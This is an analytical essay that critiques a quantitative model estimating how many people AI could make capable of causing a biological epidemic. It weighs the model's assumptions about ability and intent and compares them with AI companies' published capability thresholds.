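Multiplying the two success rates would be wrong if they described unrelated groups of people. Suppose that 1% of graduates succeed in the laboratory and 20% of all graduates could overcome the practical obstacles. If the same unusually able people tend to succeed at both, far more than 20% of those who succeed in the laboratory will also overcome the practical obstacles, but the figure will stay near 20% if laboratory success is mostly luck.

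Several reviewers of an earlier draft raised this objection, and Righetti accepted it. He estimates the second rate only for people who have already succeeded in the laboratory, which is the correct quantity to multiply. But he adjusted it by judgment instead of adding a measure of correlation, to keep the model simple enough for others to follow and change. The adjustment matters because raising the rate from 20% to the 50% in his text would multiply the number of capable novices by two and a half.

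Some reviewers still found the question too hard to answer. One thought the two kinds of success were too intertwined to separate. Another argued that a person who is good at science may be terrible at keeping a plan secret, in which case the adjustment should be small.

AI makes the adjustment harder. If it enables many more people to succeed in the laboratory, those who succeed will be less exceptional, and a smaller share of them should get past the other obstacles. To account for this, Righetti's scenario also assumes that a second trial finds AI helping graduates to write satisfactory operational plans. He expects the two effects to roughly cancel, so he leaves the rate unchanged. If AI helped only with the laboratory work, the same reasoning would give an estimate lower than 981,000.

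The success rates of the three groups are probably also correlated. If the laboratory work is easier than Righetti believes, it is presumably easier for PhDs, science graduates and everyone else. He describes his simulation as fairly simple and doesn't mention any such correlation. If the simulation treats the rates as independent, high values for one group often offset low values for another, and the total varies less than it should. The true credible interval may therefore be wider than the one he reports.

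### Whether the data can support a number

Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a US policy research organization, doubted that anyone can yet rigorously measure AI's effect on biological capability. Biological data are uncertain, results vary from place to place, and tacit knowledge affects who succeeds. The experts warned that these problems make it hard to set credible baselines or track changes over time.

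This is a serious objection to the 1% in Righetti's model. That figure comes mostly from the opinions of people who hadn't seen novices attempt the task. He rates the evidence as high for the group sizes, medium for the practical obstacles and low for laboratory success. Trials could improve the evidence on laboratory success, which is one reason he wants more of them.

His main reply is that companies and governments have to make decisions before good data exist. Someone who decides a model is safe to release has already made assumptions about how many people it would help, and writing those assumptions down lets others see where they disagree. He published an interactive version of the model so people could enter their own figures. He also recommends using the numbers alongside qualitative evidence and expects experts to revise their forecasts as they learn more.

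The reply justifies building the model, but it doesn't make the answer reliable. Researchers who use similar models can still reach very different conclusions, and Righetti gives examples from nuclear terrorism and laboratory accidents.

A figure such as 981,000 also looks more exact than it is. The top of the baseline interval is about 18 times the bottom, and the ratio for the scenario's interval is about 24. Rounding the estimates to "roughly 100,000" and "roughly a million" would lose nothing important. Righetti reports the intervals with his headline results, and he describes the baseline as "a non-trivial number, but far from anyone", which is about as strong a claim as the estimate can support.

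The intervals cover uncertainty about the inputs, but not the possibility that the model leaves out something important or groups people poorly. Education is an imperfect guide to ability, for example, and Righetti says that grouping people by wealth or initiative could also be useful. He asked the reviewers for an overall estimate as well as their inputs, partly to allow for such errors. One reviewer worried that the procedure would compound mistakes, and admitted they lost track of their own opinion while working through it.

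### Other published head counts

A simpler estimate predates today's chatbots. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Esvelt (2021), a biologist at MIT, estimated how many people with doctorates could make most known viruses for which suitable instructions existed. More than two million people had received doctorates in the life sciences or bioengineering over the previous 30 years. He assumed that one in 20 of them had any training in growing mammalian cells, and that one in 20 of those was skilled enough to succeed. These assumptions give about 5,000 people.

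Esvelt intended this estimate as a cautious minimum, so he chose low fractions and reported "over 5,000". The figure leaves out engineers and laboratory technicians, although he said many of them had the necessary skills. It reflects only skill and doesn't account for practical obstacles or people giving up.

The comparable figure in Righetti's model is six times as large, at 20% of 150,000 PhDs, or 30,000 people. Part of the gap comes from that choice of a minimum. According to Righetti, Esvelt's 2022 Senate testimony instead assumed at least 500 newly skilled people a year in the United States, counted over 20 years, and a US share of one-third of the world total. Those assumptions also give about 30,000. The match is only partly independent, because Righetti consulted that testimony when he estimated how many such people there are outside the United States. The difference between Esvelt's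 two estimates shows how much a head count can change when the same expert starts from different assumptions.

For cyberattacks, nobody appears to have published a count of the people who could carry out a particular attack. The closest work is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which includes the number of people or groups who would attempt each kind of attack. That number differs from the number capable of the attack because it leaves out those who could attack but never would, and includes those who would try and fail. It could rise because more people have become able to attack, or because more of those already able have decided to try.

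The cyberattack models also distinguish three ways AI can increase harm. It can make each attack more likely to succeed, allow attackers to launch more attacks, or make it possible to attack larger and better defended victims. The first and third may involve people doing something they couldn't do before, but the second need not. For example, a criminal group that already knows how to break into companies could use AI to attack three times as many of them, and the number of capable people would stay the same.

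## Ability, intent and the thresholds companies set

Almost none of the people capable of a hazardous task would ever attempt it. Righetti's model therefore has a separate rate for intent, the share of people who would spend at least a month of a given year trying to make a virus as a weapon. His best guess is 0.3 per million for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 0.03 for science graduates and 0.01 for everyone else. At those rates, one of the 89,000 people he considers capable would make an attempt about once a century.

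He assumes that one such attempt in five would start an epidemic, which he defines as more than 10,000 deaths. In his AI scenario, the number of capable people rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.05%.

### Why the risk rises more slowly than the head count

Most of the people AI makes capable in this scenario belong to groups with very little intent. The table multiplies Righetti's best guesses, so its totals differ from the medians of his simulation.

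| | Capable people, baseline | Capable people, AI scenario | Attempts per 1,000 years, baseline | AI scenario, intent unchanged | AI scenario, intent as he assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biology PhDs | 20,000 | 40,000 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Science graduates | 66,000 | 726,000 | 2.0 | 21.8 | 43.6 |
| Others | 66,000 | 660,000 | 0.7 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| Total (rounded) | 152,000 | 1,426,000 | 8.6 | 40.4 | 68.8 |

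In the baseline, people with PhDs make up about an eighth of those who are capable but make more than two-thirds of the attempts. If nobody's intent changed, the number of capable people would rise more than ninefold, but the number of attempts would rise less than fivefold. Righetti also assumes that intent doubles in the two groups without doctorates, which brings the increase in attempts to eightfold.

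The answers from the experts who reviewed his model followed the same pattern. Their median head count rose 4.7-fold, but their median probability of an epidemic only tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6% a year. Their median estimate of expected deaths rose even less, from 5,000 to 7,000 a year.

### How few people want to

David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that anyone thinking about terrorism should first ask why it is so rare. His answer is that most people don't want to commit it. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people.

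Manheim's argument is a good reason to think the risk is low, but not to think it would stay the same if more people became capable. The model multiplies ability by intent, so ten times as many capable people with the same intent would make ten times as many attempts, however rare attempts were at first.

It is also hard to tell from the history whether attacks are rare because few people want to carry them out or because few people can. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, too few to show whether knowledge is the real barrier.

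Righetti's estimates of intent are rough. He derives a rate of about 0.01 per million people a year from past plots with unconventional weapons. A comparison with assassination attempts on US presidents suggests 0.1, and some respondents to the 2025 forecasting survey gave rates as high as 100, which he considers unreasonable. His own range for PhDs, 0.03 to 3 per million, spans a factor of 100 and is much wider than his range for the baseline head count.

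Public records probably miss many people with intent. For one poison, Righetti found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, but some specialists felt strongly that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Intent can also change quickly while ability stays the same. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s.

### When ability affects intent

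Righetti's interviewees gave two reasons why more capable people might also be more willing to attempt an attack. First, experts are more aware that such an attack is possible, and the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was an anthrax researcher. Second, people may be more likely to try something they expect to work. A year-long project with a 1% chance of success is much less tempting than a three-month project with a 20% chance.

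The second argument is that an AI that makes people more able would also make some of them more willing. Righetti therefore doubles the intent of people without doctorates in his scenario. He leaves the PhDs' intent unchanged, although their success rate in the laboratory doubles. The increase in intent is his own judgment. No uplift study has measured whether access to AI changes what people want to do, and none is likely to, for ethical and practical reasons.

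He also varied ability and intent one at a time, for science graduates only. The baseline is about 2,000 expected deaths a year, averaged over many years, most of which would have no attack.

| What changes for science graduates | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | About 2,000 |
| Laboratory success rises from 1% to 10% | Under 10,000 |
| Intent rises from 0.03 to 1 per million | Under 33,000 |
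| Both | Over 100,000 |

The combined effect is so large because the two rates multiply. The table shows that a company that knew only how much its model raised the number of capable people could be wrong about the harm by a factor of ten or more. It doesn't show that intent matters more than ability, because the first change is a tenfold rise and the second is about 33-fold.

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people." He thinks there may be many such people, and that sooner or later one of them would use an easy way to kill millions if one existed. Transformer, which quotes the passage, adds that people with the motive for a biological attack rarely have the expertise and resources. AI could remove that protection by giving them the ability.

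Amodei and Righetti agree that wider access is dangerous, but they make different assumptions about who has the intent. Righetti assumes that PhDs are ten times as likely to try as science graduates and 30 times as likely as everyone else, so the risk rises more slowly than the number of capable people. If long training instead goes with less intent, as Amodei assumes, the people whom AI makes capable would be more dangerous on average than those who are capable now, and the risk would rise faster than the number of capable people. The survey supports Righetti, since both the experts and the superforecasters expected far more intent among PhDs, but neither assumption has much evidence behind it because there are so few past cases.

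### Novices or experts

The main reason to concentrate on novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million is willing to kill on a huge scale. A country of 300 million would have 300 such people, but its 200,000 biology PhDs would probably include none. Even a small rise in novices' success rate could then matter more than a big rise in experts' success rate.

Righetti gives another reason for studying novices. An AI system adds to the risk only by enabling people to do what they couldn't do before, and several sources suggest that experts can plausibly make such viruses already. This argument is less convincing for PhDs in general. By his own best guesses, only about 13% of people with doctorates in laboratory biology could both do the laboratory work and overcome the practical obstacles, so AI could still help many of the rest.

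Some critics of Active Site's trial argue that novices are the wrong people to test. Experts know what to ask and can judge the answers, so a better model should help them long before it helps novices. If companies wait for a trial in which novices succeed, they may first release several models that make trained people more dangerous. The critics add that many past attackers were not novices. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were also more worried about sophisticated actors.

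By Righetti's figures, if AI doubled the PhDs' success rate in the laboratory and did nothing for anyone else, the number of capable people would rise by only 13%, from 152,000 to 172,000. The expected number of attempts would rise by about 70%, so a head count would greatly understate the added risk.

Righetti's model partly builds on the work of Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson (2020), who studied the same question in general terms. They treated an attack as a series of steps and assumed that a person must complete every one. In their model, powerful actors are the most likely source of an attack even though weak actors are far more numerous, but weak actors can quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls.

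The number of steps in a task affects whether most of the people who succeed at it are experts or novices. Suppose, for illustration, that experts complete each step 90% of the time and novices 50%, and that there are 100 novices for every expert. With ten steps, 35% of experts succeed but only 0.1% of novices, so more experts than novices succeed. With three steps, the rates are 73% and 12.5%, so about 17 novices succeed for every expert who does.

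Whether AI helps novices or experts more may therefore depend on how it helps. An AI that completed whole steps would leave users fewer to do themselves, which would favor novices, the larger group. An AI that only answered difficult questions would mostly help people who could already do the rest of the work themselves.

The critics have the better argument about timing, which is a good reason to test people with training as well as novices. But novices still matter. In Righetti's scenario, people without doctorates account for about nine-tenths of the additional attempts, because a large effect on them would eventually outweigh any effect on the PhDs. The published trials don't show which group AI is helping now. The biologists in Anthropic's trial improved but didn't succeed, and Active Site tested only novices. Neither trial covered the large group in between, such as laboratory technicians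 and biology graduates with some practical experience.

### Spreading an ability and raising the ceiling

AI can increase danger by giving more people an existing ability, or by increasing the worst harm that the most skilled people can do. Righetti mainly studies the first effect, and says his estimate is better seen as a lower bound on the biological risk from a model that capable.

A head count of people who can do one fixed task includes an expert who could already do it both before and after AI assistance, so it misses the change if AI now enables that expert to do something far worse. Righetti's second scenario illustrates this by adding the assumption that AI or other technology also helps identify a more dangerous virus.

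| | Baseline | AI helps with laboratory work and planning | AI also helps identify a worse virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 89,000 | 981,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly probability of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% | 1.3% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 | 52,000 |

The last step nearly quadruples expected deaths without raising the head count. The median expert reviewer expected a larger increase, from 7,000 to 68,000 deaths a year, with the head count still at 350,000.

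Researchers could separately count how many additional people become capable of the worse task. The baseline might be close to zero, so even a few additional people could be alarming. But researchers would first have to identify the task, and the most dangerous use of a new scientific ability may be one that nobody has thought to test.

So far, the AI systems that spread existing abilities to more people have tended to be different from those that raise the ceiling on what people can do. According to Transformer, chatbots spread competence by bringing scattered knowledge together, while someone who wanted to create a new organism would need biological design tools, which are specialized AI systems that, for example, predict the structure of proteins. These tools are hard for an untrained person to use, but Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects people to start asking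 AI agents to run them and explain the results. A single system could then both spread abilities and raise the ceiling.

Some of OpenAI's newer tests are about how far AI could extend what experts can do. One that Turner describes gave GPT-6.2 the background to 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked it to predict whether each experiment would support a given hypothesis. Another measured how well the model could invent new methods in computational biology. A high score on either would suggest that AI can help good scientists do better research, but it would be weak evidence of how many untrained people could complete a known task.

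### What the companies' thresholds refer to

AI companies' safety policies address both the spread of existing dangerous abilities and a higher ceiling on what anyone can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a threshold for each in biology and chemistry. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help "that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats." It reaches the "Critical" threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without human intervention once someone connects it to the right equipment.

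Anthropic has a similar pair of thresholds. The lower one, described at the beginning, covers significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds. The higher one covers help to better-resourced teams with expert support who want to make new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a different kind of threshold. It refers to help for actors with low to medium resources that results in additional expected harm on a severe scale.

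| Threshold | Whose ability | What it refers to | Number of people or success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Help to a person | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or the model itself | Help to a person, or what the model can do alone | None |
| Anthropic, lower | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Help to a person or group | None |
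| Anthropic, higher | Better-resourced teams with experts | Help to a group | None |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Expected harm | None |

None of the companies defines its thresholds by a number of people. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, objects that the High threshold doesn't make clear whether a model has to enable 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. Among Righetti's 20 million science graduates, 0.01% would be 2,000 people. The same objection applies to Anthropic's lower threshold, since "significantly help" could describe either share.

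OpenAI's definition of a novice excludes complete beginners. Many of Active Site's participants would probably qualify as novices, because half had a background in biological subjects, but the English and film students in Zhang and colleagues' study would not. The framework also sets a baseline for comparison, which is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Active Site's control group, which had the internet but no AI, came close to this baseline. Keeping the baseline fixed avoids the "boiling frog" problem described earlier.

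No company has published a trial result that would automatically meet its threshold. Read literally, OpenAI's wording requires that some novices succeed with the model who would have failed without it. Even a small difference in success rates should therefore be enough, provided it is clear and the task is complete and realistic. Active Site's result would not meet that standard, but its trial was too small to show that the models were below the threshold.

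In practice, the companies decide by judgment. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff weighs the evidence and makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can approve or reject. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October, lists eight biological and chemical evaluations, none of which appears from its title to be a trial with human participants. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating several models as having reached its lower threshold, although none of the biologists in its virology trial of Mythos Preview had written a working protocol. Transformer reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the company said it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

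That caution is sensible when the trials are small and mistakes could be very harmful. It also means outsiders can't tell from a company's decision how many people the company thinks its model makes capable of a hazardous task.

Google DeepMind's threshold is the closest to what ultimately matters but the hardest to test. Additional expected harm depends on how many people become capable, how many of them would act and how much damage they would do. An uplift study measures only part of the first factor. Any claim that an AI system is above or below the threshold therefore requires something like Righetti's whole model, including the estimates of intent that he considers among the weakest.

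OpenAI's policy also depends on intent, though less explicitly. Its High threshold concerns only what novices can do, but the harm OpenAI associates with it is a significant increase in the likelihood and frequency of terrorist attacks. More ability leads to more attacks only if some of the newly capable people want to carry them out.

OpenAI may soon change its wording. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), the company said it would revise the framework to reflect the abilities of future models. It was still using the existing thresholds in September, when *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* defines cyber risk to include both kinds of danger: lowering "the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and increasing the damage an attack can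 do.

### From a head count to "severe harm"

OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Righetti applies this definition to his AI scenario, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Using a US Federal Emergency Management Agency figure of $8.75 million per life, he values the additional harm at about $100 billion a year. He concludes that the scenario meets OpenAI's definition, and that a model which created it would need targeted safeguards.

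The conclusion about safeguards is reasonable, but the comparison is less exact than it appears. The number of deaths fits the definition, while $100 billion falls short of "hundreds of billions". Only his second scenario, at about $440 billion, clearly reaches that level.

OpenAI also doesn't say whether "thousands" means the toll of a single event or a yearly average. If it means a single event, every epidemic in Righetti's model qualifies, with or without AI, because he counts only those that kill more than 10,000 people. A company would then need to decide how likely such an event must be before it acts, and OpenAI's definition gives no probability. If it means a yearly average, as Righetti assumes, his baseline of 2,000 deaths a year qualifies even without the AI, so only the additional deaths can matter to a decision about a model.

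The result also depends on whose estimates the company uses. The expert reviewers' medians imply about 2,000 additional deaths a year, a sixth of Righetti's figure. That is barely "thousands" of deaths, and at Righetti's value per life it equals less than $20 billion.
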